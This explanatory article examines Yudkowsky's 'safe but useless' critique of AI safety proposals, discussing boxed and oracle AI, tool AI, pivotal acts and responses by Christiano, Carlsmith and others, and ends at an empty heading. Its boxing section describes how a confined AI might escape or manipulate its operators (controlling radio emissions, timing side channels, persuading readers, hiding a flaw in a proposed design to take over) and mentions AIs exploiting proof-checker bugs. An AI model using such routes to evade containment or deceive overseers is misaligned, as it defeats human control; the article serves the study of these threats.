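# "Safe but useless": Yudkowsky's warning about AI safety proposals that cripple the AI

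## What the warning says

"Safe but useless" is a criticism of proposals for making artificial intelligence safe. It means that a proposal might well prevent a disaster, but only by restricting the AI until it can do nothing that matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who has warned since the early 2000s that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, set out the criticism in June 2016 on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles that he helped to found. The page, *Safe but useless*, is a few paragraphs long, but readers need some vocabulary to follow it.

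Yudkowsky has in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most kinds of intellectual work, unlike narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, while *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Either definition works here.

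Alignment means making an AI pursue what its makers intend, even when it could do otherwise. Arbital's *AI alignment* compares this to pointing a rocket in the right direction. It treats alignment as part of building an AI, just as engineers treat keeping a bridge up as part of designing it and have no separate theory of "bridge safety".

An AI is passively safe, on the other hand, when it is too weak or too confined to do great damage, whatever its goals. A pocket calculator is passively safe. Bengio and colleagues define safety as being unlikely to cause harm. Both a calculator and a well-aligned AGI would meet that definition, so the word "safe" alone hides the distinction that matters most here. Yudkowsky's side of the debate approves only of alignment. Arbital files the 2016 page under the topic "advanced safety", which it summarizes in one line: an agent is really safe when it could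 do anything and chooses to do what the programmer wants.

### Scissors, clay and a rock

Yudkowsky defines "safe but useless" as an accusation against a safety measure that makes an AI safe only if people enforce it so strictly that the AI becomes useless. He says that this type of safety implies uselessness and, "conversely", that any AI powerful enough to be useful will still be unsafe. The two statements are actually contrapositives, so they are logically equivalent. If Yudkowsky is right about a design, its designer can't make it both safe and useful, whichever property they start with.

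Yudkowsky illustrates the warning with scissors. A manufacturer can make "safety scissors" only just sharp enough to cut paper, but a determined person can still do some damage with them. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber removes the danger but also stops the scissors from cutting paper. Yudkowsky grants that the padded scissors might still cut clay, but replies that this is no defense unless somebody can name something very useful that people can do by cutting clay.

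Taken literally, the scissors comparison doesn't help Yudkowsky much. Schools routinely hand out blunt scissors that cut paper, and nearly everyone accepts that a determined child could hurt someone with them. They are "unsafe" only because he counts any damage at all against them. For the argument to apply to AI, the damage an AI could still do when capable enough to be useful has to be intolerable, and the comparison gives no reason to think it is.

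That reason has to come from elsewhere in his work. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that carries out one decisive task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He believes that an AI strong enough to be worth having, if built with present methods, would fail even this very lax standard. His charge depends on that belief rather than on an overly strict standard of safety, as a reader of the scissors passage might suspect.

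The AI counterpart to the clay on the 2016 page is a superintelligence allowed to report only whether a given theorem follows from the standard axioms of set theory. It is probably quite safe, but nobody knows how to use it to save the world.

Yudkowsky closes the page by joking that anyone who wants to study the matter mathematically could take a rock as the ideal model of a safe but useless agent, since it combines maximal safety with minimum usefulness. This limiting case shows that harmlessness alone is easy to achieve, so a proof that a design can't hurt anybody is no argument for building it.

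### Two thresholds

Two quantities that the 2016 page leaves implicit make its logic easier to check. Both are levels of power, meaning how much an AI can bring about in the world through whatever channels it has. The safety ceiling, *C*, is the highest level at which a system is still passively safe. The usefulness floor, *F*, is the lowest level at which it can do the good that people ask of it. A system is passively safe at or below *C* and useful at or above *F*, so some level of power meets both conditions exactly when *F* ≤ *C*. Calling a proposal safe but useless means claiming that *C* < *F* for that proposal.

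Suppose power runs from 0 to 10, with the ceiling at 3 and the floor at 7. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured any of these quantities.

| Power setting | Passively safe? | Useful? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the rock) | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 5 | no | no |
| 8 | no | yes |

At 2 the AI can't do serious harm or do the job. At 8 it can do the job, and only its goals determine whether it causes a catastrophe. The scissors analogy obscures the row for 5, because the sharpness that cuts paper is nearly the same as the sharpness that cuts skin. The AI, by contrast, is dangerous but still unable to do the job at every level between 3 and 7, so a designer who compromises by choosing a level in the middle gets neither safety nor usefulness.

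One of three ways out is better confinement, which could raise the ceiling from 3 to 7. This requires a barrier that lets through effects worth a 7 and still stops the harm that an AI with bad goals could do at 7. A thicker wall around the AI doesn't raise the ceiling. It only lowers the AI's setting, perhaps from 8 to 2, which is what Yudkowsky is complaining about.

Alternatively, somebody could lower the floor from 7 to 3 by finding a valuable use that takes less power than people had supposed. Yudkowsky invites this when he asks what cutting clay is good for. Raising the ceiling to 5 and lowering the floor to 5 would also be enough.

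Alignment changes neither number. The builders run the system at 8, well above the ceiling, and rely on its goals rather than its weakness for safety. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which does not melt down as long as people actively maintain the design properties that prevent it. He thinks alignment is possible but that humanity is not on course to achieve it in time. He writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

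A defender of some proposal might object to two simplifications in the model. It treats the ceiling as a sharp line, but risk presumably rises gradually, so the ceiling's position depends partly on how much risk people will accept. It also puts the power to help and the power to harm on one scale. If the two can vary separately, an AI could be at 8 in designing medicines and at 1 in deceiving its operators, and the model wouldn't cover that case. Yudkowsky answers in the 2022 list that the best methods for solving the problems people want solved carry over readily to problems they would rather leave alone, just as nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. This is obviously right for cars, because color has nothing to do with driving, but the analogy can't settle whether chemistry and deception are related in the same way, since that depends on what actual AI systems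 are like.

### Too confined, or too weak

A system below the ceiling may be a strong AI that its makers have restricted, or an AI without much ability to begin with. People who use the phrase don't always distinguish the two. Yudkowsky's notation in *AGI Ruin* allows for both. He describes the passively safe level as a low level of "intelligence*capability", where the asterisk means multiplication and capability seems to mean something like the means to act. Loosely, the product stays small if either factor does.

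The objection to restricted strong AI is the older of the two. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares recall it in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the page *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* About fifteen years earlier, skeptics used to say that nobody would be dumb enough to give an advanced AI much freedom, and that its builders would surely lock it up and let it deal only with trained gatekeepers. Yudkowsky and Soares answered that it is not hard to stop an AI from affecting the world. Its owners could bury the machines under twelve meters of concrete and let nobody near them. The AI would then harm no one, but it would not cure cancer either. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar point in 2010, when he called a perfectly leakproof simulated world "impossible, or at least pointless", a phrase that *On Controllability of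 AI* (2020) repeats.

The computers buried in concrete and the rock both score 0 on the toy scale, but the computers may contain a mind of enormous ability that would regain its power to act as soon as somebody dug it out. For this reason, the multiplication shouldn't be taken too seriously. Yudkowsky adds that anything substantially smarter than people is a threat given any realistic means of acting, and that merely producing outputs for humans to look at is probably enough. If so, limiting the AI's power to act achieves very little until that power is almost zero, at which point the AI is about as useless as the buried computers.

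Point 5 of the 2022 list mainly targets weak AI. Yudkowsky says there that he has also called the problem the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. He reports that people keep asking him why nobody just uses AI for some task X that seems safe, and he gives two replies. Sometimes X takes powerful thinking that is not passively safe, which puts X above the ceiling, in this report's terms. More commonly, he says, X is safe enough but will not prevent Facebook AI Research, his example of a careless competitor, from destroying the world six months later, which puts X below the floor. Here he compares the safe AI to a sponge instead of a rock. A sponge would serve if all anyone needed was an object that doesn't do dangerous things, but it would not stop the competitor.

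The sponge illustrates a different point from the rock. In 2016 Yudkowsky's objection to a useless AI was that it did no good, but in 2022 it was that other people are building AIs too, so a cautious laboratory with a harmless system doesn't change what the next laboratory will do. The 2022 argument assumes, as the scissors example did not, that rivals are close behind, that at least one of them is reckless, and that only a powerful AI could stop them. Someone who thinks governments could restrain the rivals can accept everything on the 2016 page and still reject point 5.

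### How much the charge claims

As Yudkowsky defined it in 2016, the accusation applies to one proposal at a time, because the level of restriction needed for safety and the level that makes the AI useless may differ between proposals. A critic has to show that the proposed measure makes the AI safe only above a certain level of enforcement, and that an AI restricted that much can do nothing worth the trouble.

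Calling a proposal "safe but useless" is a strong objection only if its supporters offer it as an answer to the dangers of AGI, or as a way to get AGI's great benefits without those dangers. Usefulness depends on the purpose, and Yudkowsky did not claim that all safe AI is useless. A chess program, for example, is about as harmless as software gets, and it is useful to people who want to play chess.

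Rebutting the charge doesn't take a general theory of safety. It takes one example of a use that matters enough and that the restricted system really could carry out. When Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to do enough good by cutting clay, he is describing what people had thought of by 2016. A new idea could make that claim false, so the strength of the argument depends on how thoroughly people have looked for such uses.

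It is not entirely clear how much good an AI must do to count as useful. In the scissors passage Yudkowsky asks for "something very useful", but two paragraphs later he complains that nobody knows how to save the world with the theorem-checking AI. These are very different demands, since a reliable source of new vaccines would meet the first and might fall well short of the second. Two people who agree entirely about what a restricted AI can do may still disagree about whether it is useless, because they set different thresholds. Yudkowsky sets his very high, at what he calls a pivotal act, a deed that changes the world's prospects with AI decisively for the better.

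He has also widened the claim. The 2016 definition concerned "a proposed AI safety measure". By 2022, he considered one of his two replies "almost always" the answer to people who suggest a safe task. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Soares state as a general rule that an unaligned AI smarter than humans is useless if it is too constrained to affect the world, and unsafe once it is allowed to affect the world enough to be useful. Under this rule, no level of constraint makes such an AI both safe and useful. The 2016 page left open whether a particular design could be both, and judged this by what the design lets through and what anyone could do with it.

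## Boxed AI, question-answering AI and tool AI

One way to make a strong AI passively safe is to restrict its output. Its builders let it think as well as it can but close its channels to the outside world until nothing dangerous can get through. This is called boxing, and an AI that may only answer questions is called an oracle. The theorem-checking AI on Yudkowsky's 2016 page results from a long series of such restrictions. An unfinished Arbital dialogue between two characters, Alice and Bob, adds these restrictions one at a time.

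### From an oracle to a single bit

Alice first proposes an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that it will stay within that limit only if its builders give it a stable goal of doing so, which is difficult to define formally. Alice thinks this must still be easier and safer than building an AI that acts. Bob asks how much safer, because the restriction also limits what the AI can achieve. He compares the oracle with a genie, an AI that carries out orders in the world. A genie that could build its own nanotechnology might stop other AIs from becoming superintelligent, at least for a while. An oracle could hardly do that unless its owners asked it how to build such a system, and then it would no longer really be an oracle. Bob argues that if the oracle were only 0.01% safer than the genie, or 99.9% as difficult to build, it would not be worth the lost chance of success.

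Bob admits that these figures are extreme, and they don't show that an oracle's real advantage is small. But they suggest that builders comparing the two should first decide what they would use the oracle for, and then ask how much safer it is when used that way. For example, an oracle that writes the code for a genie is as useful as the genie and no easier to build safely.

Alice then puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for sending answers. The AI can no longer act directly, so its owners give up everything a genie could have done for them. Bob worries about tricks that people aren't clever enough to foresee. For instance, the currents in the AI's transistors affect the radio waves that leave the chamber, and the AI might learn to control those waves. To keep it from working out how its computations affect them, Alice runs the AI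 inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware, which presumably also makes it a poor adviser on computer hardware.

Bob next objects that the AI can still manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice replies that she won't tell it about people. Bob thinks it could deduce a lot about them from its own code, so this precaution removes little danger. It also makes the AI much less useful, since an AI that knows nothing about human beings can't say much about medicine or politics.

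Alice now limits the answers to a few bits. An answer of *k* bits can only be one of 2^*k* messages, so ten bits allow 1,024, far too few for a blueprint or a persuasive letter. Bob points out that the AI could send extra information by varying how long it takes to reply, so Alice controls the timing as well. The owners can no longer get designs, explanations or computer code, which are most of what anyone would want from a superintelligence.

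Alice still sees a use for a single bit. She would ask which of two policies is more likely to get the world out of its trouble with AI. Bob won't trust the answer, because an AI with bad goals could name the policy that leads to a hostile AI later. Alice objects that the AI can't coordinate with AIs that don't exist yet. Bob says there is proof that it can, but his argument doesn't need this, because the AI has a motive to lie if it prefers the future under one of the policies for any reason.

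In Alice's final design, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI looks for a proof in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. The proof goes into a checker, which outputs 1 if every step is valid and 0 if not. Thermite, a powder that burns hot enough to melt steel, then destroys it. Bob agrees that this system might work.

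The theorem checker is safer than the policy question because the AI can't get a 1 out of a sound checker without a valid proof, whereas it was free to name either policy. Both answers take only one bit, so the size of the answer doesn't explain the difference. The AI can withhold a proof, so the owners learn very little from a 0, but they can believe every 1, however hostile the AI may be. They can only ask about pure mathematics, though, and can only confirm statements they thought of themselves.

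Bob calls the result useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She answers that the box could advance mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. He grants that some fields would be decades ahead if MIRI had owned the box for its whole history, but he thinks MIRI's own field would be ahead by only a week or a month. Its researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove, and most of their work is thinking up the theorems. This is an insider's guess about one institute's research, so it doesn't rule out that others could find a use for the box.

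Alice's last idea is to let the AI suggest theorems too. It might propose the form of a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors with the same goals. This would help MIRI much more, but Bob fears that the AI would hide a flaw in the proposed design and use it to take over. The AI again has a rich channel and many ways to influence future AI.

According to Arbital's *Boxed AI*, the general difficulty is designing a channel that the AI can't use to manipulate its operators but that still provides information that matters to larger events. The page also covers attempts to give the AI preferences that leave it no incentive to escape or manipulate anyone. Such preferences would help, but creating them is alignment work, which boxing was supposed to make unnecessary.

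### A person as the AI's hands

In the 2025 supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares restate the objection without any exotic escape routes. They imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, also called Alice, through whom everyone hopes to get miraculous new technology. Alice will almost certainly have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, because she is helping to build something no human could have built alone. The AI can then act in the physical world through her.

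Alice can follow her instructions faithfully and still build something harmful, because the plan itself is harmful. The argument doesn't require her to be gullible, though people often take it for a claim that a clever AI could talk its way past any guard. Yudkowsky believes that claim too. He once bet someone that he could play the AI in a private chat and persuade them, as gatekeeper, to let him out, and he won twenty dollars.

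The argument depends heavily on the phrase "doesn't fully understand". A patient doesn't understand how a drug works, but a clinical trial can show whether it works. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that checking a superintelligence's invention is like inspecting a machine from an alien civilization that has a strong incentive to trick the inspectors. A trial is good at catching honest mistakes but much worse at catching an effect designed to appear after the trial ends. So the argument is strong for inventions that people can only test, but weak when they can fully check a result without trusting whoever produced it.

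### Google Maps as a model for AGI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the whole debate had started from the wrong picture of an oracle, as an agent that its makers held captive. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, and a reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky proposed an AGI that he called a tool, which would work like Google Maps. Google Maps scores each possible route on things like distance and traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the user to follow it or ask for another.

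In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximize some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. The agent then carries out *A*, while the tool displays *A* with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Programmers can separate the two steps in practically all existing software, so he saw no reason why they couldn't leave out the agent's second step. The tool isn't instructed to maximize *P* in the world, so he expected it to make mistakes but not to deceive anyone. He thought such a system could be extraordinarily useful, perhaps even for solving alignment.

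Yudkowsky replied the same year, mostly disputing that such an AI would be safe. A program told to "show the user a plan" has to choose among an enormous number of possible explanations, which makes the task harder than it sounds in English. If it picks the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth, it is already modeling the user and selecting its output for the effect on him. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease and the planner answers that he will certainly die of it soon. The patient then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. A planner that selected its answers only for good outcomes might tell lies that led to outcomes it rated as good.

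He also doubted that users could check what they saw. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could recommend a pawn move, but the recommendation came from a search through billions of possible sequences. A planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that would supposedly cure cancer, and biologists would have to trust its prediction of how the protein folds.

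These are good reasons not to call a planner safe just because it only displays its plans. They don't show that a tool would be useless, and Yudkowsky left open that such a planner might be the best design. He insisted only that building one safely would take the same specialists as building an agent. His remarks on the market cast more doubt on a tool's usefulness. He noted that most software already acts without human approval, which is often too slow or too expensive. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, for example, and trading programs place orders in microseconds.

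Neither Yudkowsky nor Karnofsky described the language models of the early 2020s very well. These systems could handle a huge range of intellectual tasks but showed little ability to pursue a goal over many steps. This supports Karnofsky's claim that general intelligence need not come as an agent. But the models weren't much like Google Maps either, since no programmer had written a step that scores the options on a parameter *P*, and users couldn't see the real reasons for an answer.

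Companies have since turned the same kind of model into agents that run code and use the web. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI laboratories are making every effort to connect their systems to the internet, because an AI that reads people's email can earn more. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) describes Claude, Anthropic's AI, as trustworthy enough to leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks. Karnofsky's expectation that AGI would be a tool by default looks wrong. His claim about safety is still largely untested, because the leading developers didn't keep their systems as tools for long. He was right that the execution step is separable, but this also made that step easy to add.

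### The Riemann hypothesis in 2026

Alice's sample question now has an answer. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to a promising situation and that Claude then far outpaced him. The explanation is about as hard to read as Deep Blue's search tree, since it runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026).

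Mathematicians accepted the proof within days anyway, because it was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported the same day that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. One independent checker went through the entire proof in under 28 minutes. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's 17 million lines of code prove exactly that statement.

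Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of another old conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, also with versions in Lean. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products of its entries with the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the determinant of an *n* × *n* matrix takes only polynomially many additions and multiplications. Anthropic proved that the permanent takes at least about 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)), for some constant *c* > 0, which eventually exceeds every polynomial in *n*. Aaronson (2026) remarks in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Lean certifies such proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

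So Bob was right that people can trust a checked proof from an untrusted source. His concession assumed a sound checker, though, and ensuring that took some work in 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people wondered whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the requested proof. He had never seen an agent try this unless somebody told it to, but researchers found a spate of bugs in Lean's core checker and in others. Breitner built a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and the community used it on the Riemann proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran their checks on an inert export of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

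The events of November had little in common with Alice's box apart from the checking. Claude worked closely with Alpöge, and mathematicians received the whole argument, since they want to understand its ideas as well as know that it is valid. They would have learned from a single bit from the Moon only that the hypothesis is true, which most already believed.

The theorems have done nothing obvious for alignment, so Bob's view that such theorems wouldn't help has held up so far. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the VP ≠ VNP result interests mostly complexity theorists for now. It is also hard to see how a fact about prime numbers would make an AI safer. Even Snider, who considers the Riemann proof good news, cites the AI's skill and good behavior, not any use for the theorem. Yudkowsky took the same skill as a warning. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he argued that the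 methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI.

### Proofs about programs and machines

However, his reasoning has a gap, because software engineers often know which theorem they want proved, even though MIRI's researchers seldom did. They want proof, for example, that no input can make a program reveal a password, or that an aircraft's controller never commands a forbidden maneuver. A boxed AI could write the program along with a proof that it has the required property, and people would run the program only if a trusted checker accepted the proof. Such a box would be far more useful than one that only settles conjectures about numbers, and its owners still wouldn't need to trust the AI's claims.

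Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for this approach in 2023. They want powerful AIs to produce code with a proof that it obeys stated rules, and hardware that runs only such code. In 2024 David Dalrymple and a large group of colleagues described a broader family of methods, which they called guaranteed safe AI. These methods require a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that can certify that the AI meets the specification according to the model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up the Safeguarded AI program, directed by Dalrymple, to develop tools of this kind.

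The proofs of 2026 make the verifier look much more attainable than it did when they wrote. If AI can produce and formalize a proof of 17 million lines, the labor of proving things about software may soon stop being the main obstacle. People still have to say what they want proved, which is difficult even in mathematics. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) warns that Lean may check a different theorem from the one the author intended. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A passage from that post, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mathstodon, puts the number of theorems with Lean code at 290. In around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but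 a reader who saw only that the code passed the checker could easily have been misled.

The consequences may be worse for a program, because it runs outside the box. Suppose that an AI supplies an encryption routine with a valid proof that it always produces the right output. If nobody thought to specify timing, the routine could still leak the secret key through small differences in how long it takes. This is Bob's timing problem again, and the proof doesn't protect against it. Even an honest programmer might leave such a leak by accident, and a hostile AI would look for any such omission in the specification.

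Engineers designed the machines that run software and can describe them in detail, but nobody has a comparable description of a human body or an economy. To prove that a new molecule won't harm patients, the AI would need a mathematical model of human biology, and the proof would be only as good as that model. The people in charge would also have to define "harm" precisely enough for a proof checker, including kinds of harm that they haven't thought of. Formal proof can therefore make a boxed AI useful for a good deal of software and some hardware. It is much less useful for medicines, political advice or the design of a new AI, because people would have to answer many of the questions they wanted to ask the AI before they could write a complete specification.

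## Pivotal acts as the measure of usefulness

A boxed AI that wrote provably correct software would be worth a fortune, but Yudkowsky could still call it useless because its owners couldn't use it to change whether somebody else builds a catastrophic AI. He has the same complaint about the sponge. By this standard, a useful AI must at least make a pivotal act possible.

### What counts as pivotal

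Arbital defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Nobody can observe effects that far ahead, so in practice people ask whether the act "upsets the gameboard", meaning it settles the contest with dangerous AI in humanity's favor or drastically improves the odds. Until November 2021, Arbital also counted disasters as pivotal, including an AI's conquest of the universe. Researchers kept needing a word for the beneficial acts alone, so Yudkowsky agreed to narrow the term, and the disasters became "existential catastrophes". In older texts, an AI that could perform a pivotal act might therefore be no help at all, because the act could be destroying the world, which is probably much easier than saving it.

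The older page's examples of pivotal acts included enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people were far smarter than anyone alive, and preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, even temporarily. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis were not pivotal, because neither would affect the alignment problem.

Arbital calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that people should take special care not to stretch it. When a project turns out to matter less than its supporters thought, they may argue that it is still relevant through a longer chain of effects. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for AI safety. A researcher who wants to write about self-driving trucks could argue that unemployed truckers slow the economy, that a slow economy makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are worse at avoiding an AI arms race. Each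 link may hold to some extent. But Google Maps would qualify by the same reasoning, since it shortens alignment researchers' commutes, and the funder would end up paying for papers that academics would have written anyway.

According to Arbital, such arguments usually treat the project as one of many inputs into a large pool of good things. The set-theory oracle has this problem because it would add to mathematics, which many other people are also advancing and which helps alignment only a little.

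Arbital contrasts this with a genie that can build advanced nanotechnology but may not model human minds in detail. Its owners have it make a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times human speed, which gives each one about 5,000 years of working time in the six months before a rival catches up. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but Arbital counts the upload as pivotal because it replaces a rushed race with practically unlimited time to check the work. The genie's contribution is also unique, since nobody else would be supplying uploads.

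Arbital also compares AI development to turning over cards until an ace appears. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic, and the other cards are lesser AIs. A joker that permanently stops any ace from appearing would matter enormously, for better or worse. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that raised it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, and one that slowed the dealing by 1% would hardly matter.

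Yudkowsky is not persuaded by the argument that consumers want voice assistants rather than AGI. Companies can sell voice assistants for years without making the first AGI any more likely to be safe, just as adding other cards to a shuffled deck doesn't change the chance that the first ace is red. But unlike cards, AIs can change how people build later ones. Whether ordinary AIs can help people make an otherwise dangerous AGI safe is a large part of what Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about.

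### Why a weak AI is supposed to fail

Four points in *AGI Ruin* make up the argument that only a dangerous AI could be useful enough:

1. Other groups will soon be able to build an AI that could destroy the world (point 4).
2. To stop them, the first groups with AGI must use it for some very large act (point 6).
3. No passively safe AI can perform such an act (point 7).
4. The builders must therefore run an AI that could kill everyone, and must have designed it not to (point 9).

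Yudkowsky argues that weaker and weaker groups will become able to build AGI because the chips that run AI are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He thinks restraint by the leading developers would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. He estimates that five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leader can. He doesn't derive these figures, and they needn't be exact, but the argument requires the gap to be too short for slower remedies.

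Yudkowsky gives less support for his claim that a single large act is needed. If any one of many groups could end the world, something has to stop all of them or protect the world from whatever they build. It doesn't follow that this has to be one act, or that the owners of the first AGI have to carry it out.

"Burn all GPUs" is Yudkowsky's usual example of a large enough act. GPUs are the chips used to train and run most advanced AI, and he imagines an AGI building nanomachines that find and destroy them all. He says he does not advocate this, because the machines would have to work in an extremely complicated open environment, which would make the task needlessly hard to align. He offers it as a "mild overestimate" of the power needed to stop everyone else, partly because he thinks every known pivotal act is too far outside acceptable politics for him to propose.

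Yudkowsky uses the example as a test, asking how a proposed alignment method would help align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He finds that many clever-sounding proposals fail this test, either because the system is too weak or because it would no longer be easy to align. But he doesn't explain how he knows that the example only mildly overestimates the power needed. If a much gentler measure would be enough, a method could fail his test and still be good enough.

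Yudkowsky gives a short argument for his claim that there are no pivotal weak acts. Rival developers are about as capable as the people who want to stop them, and they don't want to be stopped. If people could stop these developers with their present abilities, they could do so without waiting for AI. Since they can't, they would need an AI that does things they could not work out for themselves. He concludes that such an AI can't be safe merely because it is weak.

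That last step needs more support. Chess programs find moves that no grandmaster would find, and they are harmless, so exceeding people at something is not enough to make an AI dangerous. The step holds only if the abilities needed to stop rivals are dangerous ones. They obviously are for an AI that hunts down GPUs with nanomachines, but Yudkowsky makes the claim about every possible method. He relies on a general judgment that stopping all other AGIs takes a lot of power, and on people having looked for a weak act without finding one. The failed search is some evidence, but it can't justify his flat statement that no such act exists, particularly since few people had spent much time looking by 2022.

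If Yudkowsky is right, the builders can't rehearse a pivotal act. He points out that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. The AI's good behavior would have to carry over from safe training tasks to a dangerous one it had never performed. Also, any AI capable enough to perform a pivotal act would be too capable to be safe, whatever its design.

### Many small contributions

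Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's list within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, but thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided. He argues that aligned AI could advance alignment research and demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is. It could also use up the "free energy", such as easy ways of making money, that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. These contributions could greatly reduce the total risk even if no single one is decisive.

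The deck shows why this objection is serious. Suppose it holds a hundred aces, ten of them red, and eighty ordinary cards that each turn one black ace red. Each of these cards improves the odds by one percentage point, which Arbital calls desirable but not pivotal. Together they raise the share of red aces from 10% to 90%, which is Arbital's own example of a pivotal change. Someone who judged the cards one at a time would throw out all eighty. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this kind of combined improvement as a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". He thinks looking for discrete pivotal acts can easily mislead people about what the world needs, since a very large number of actors might together make the necessary improvements.

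Some of the improvements he lists would take a lot of labor but little genius. For example, AI might formally verify so much of the world's software that a rogue AI would find it far harder to hack into other computers. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't cover this kind of help. He divides acts into those that people can already perform and those that they couldn't work out for themselves. Verifying software on that scale fits neither category, because people know how to do it but lack the resources.

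Small contributions can add up, but that is no reason to stretch the term "pivotal act" to cover them. Most projects don't turn any aces red, and a thousand papers about truck drivers would leave the odds unchanged. The eighty cards also have to come up before the first black ace. Yudkowsky expects a careless rival to be within months of the leader, which leaves little time for gradual improvement.

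Christiano disputes this picture. He thinks that by the time an AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AIs will either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. Yudkowsky's claim about weak acts concerns what it would take to change "the current world", but Christiano expects the world to be different by the time anyone faces that choice, because defenders will already have had years of help from slightly weaker AIs. Both views are forecasts, and Christiano admits that he states most of his disagreements without argument.

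*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* recommends speaking of an "AI defense system" instead of a single pivotal act, which leaves open what form the protection takes. Such a system would still need an aligned AI capable enough to run it. If that is correct, part of Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds, because spreading the work over many actions doesn't remove the need to align a strong AI. It is less clear whether that AI has to be strong enough to kill everyone, since a defense made of many limited systems might not need any single AI with that much power.

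Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, start from a different view of how technology changes society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will be limited because people and organizations will adapt much more slowly. For instance, an AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still took years. They complain that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its belief that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they favor many defenses, not only alignment, and want society's resilience to become central.

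If they are right, a careless developer's dangerous AI would not necessarily end the world, and nobody has to stop every developer. A vaccine factory or a well-protected power grid would then be much more useful than Yudkowsky allows. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) answers that a superintelligence could prepare many attacks at once and would need only one to work. People might anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still miss most of the possible ones. This reply is strong if the AI is vastly smarter than people and can act quickly in the physical world. Against a system only somewhat smarter than people, each extra defense could make a real difference. The value of resilience therefore depends on how long AI stays in that middle range and how much people strengthen their defenses in that time.

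### Who should do the stopping

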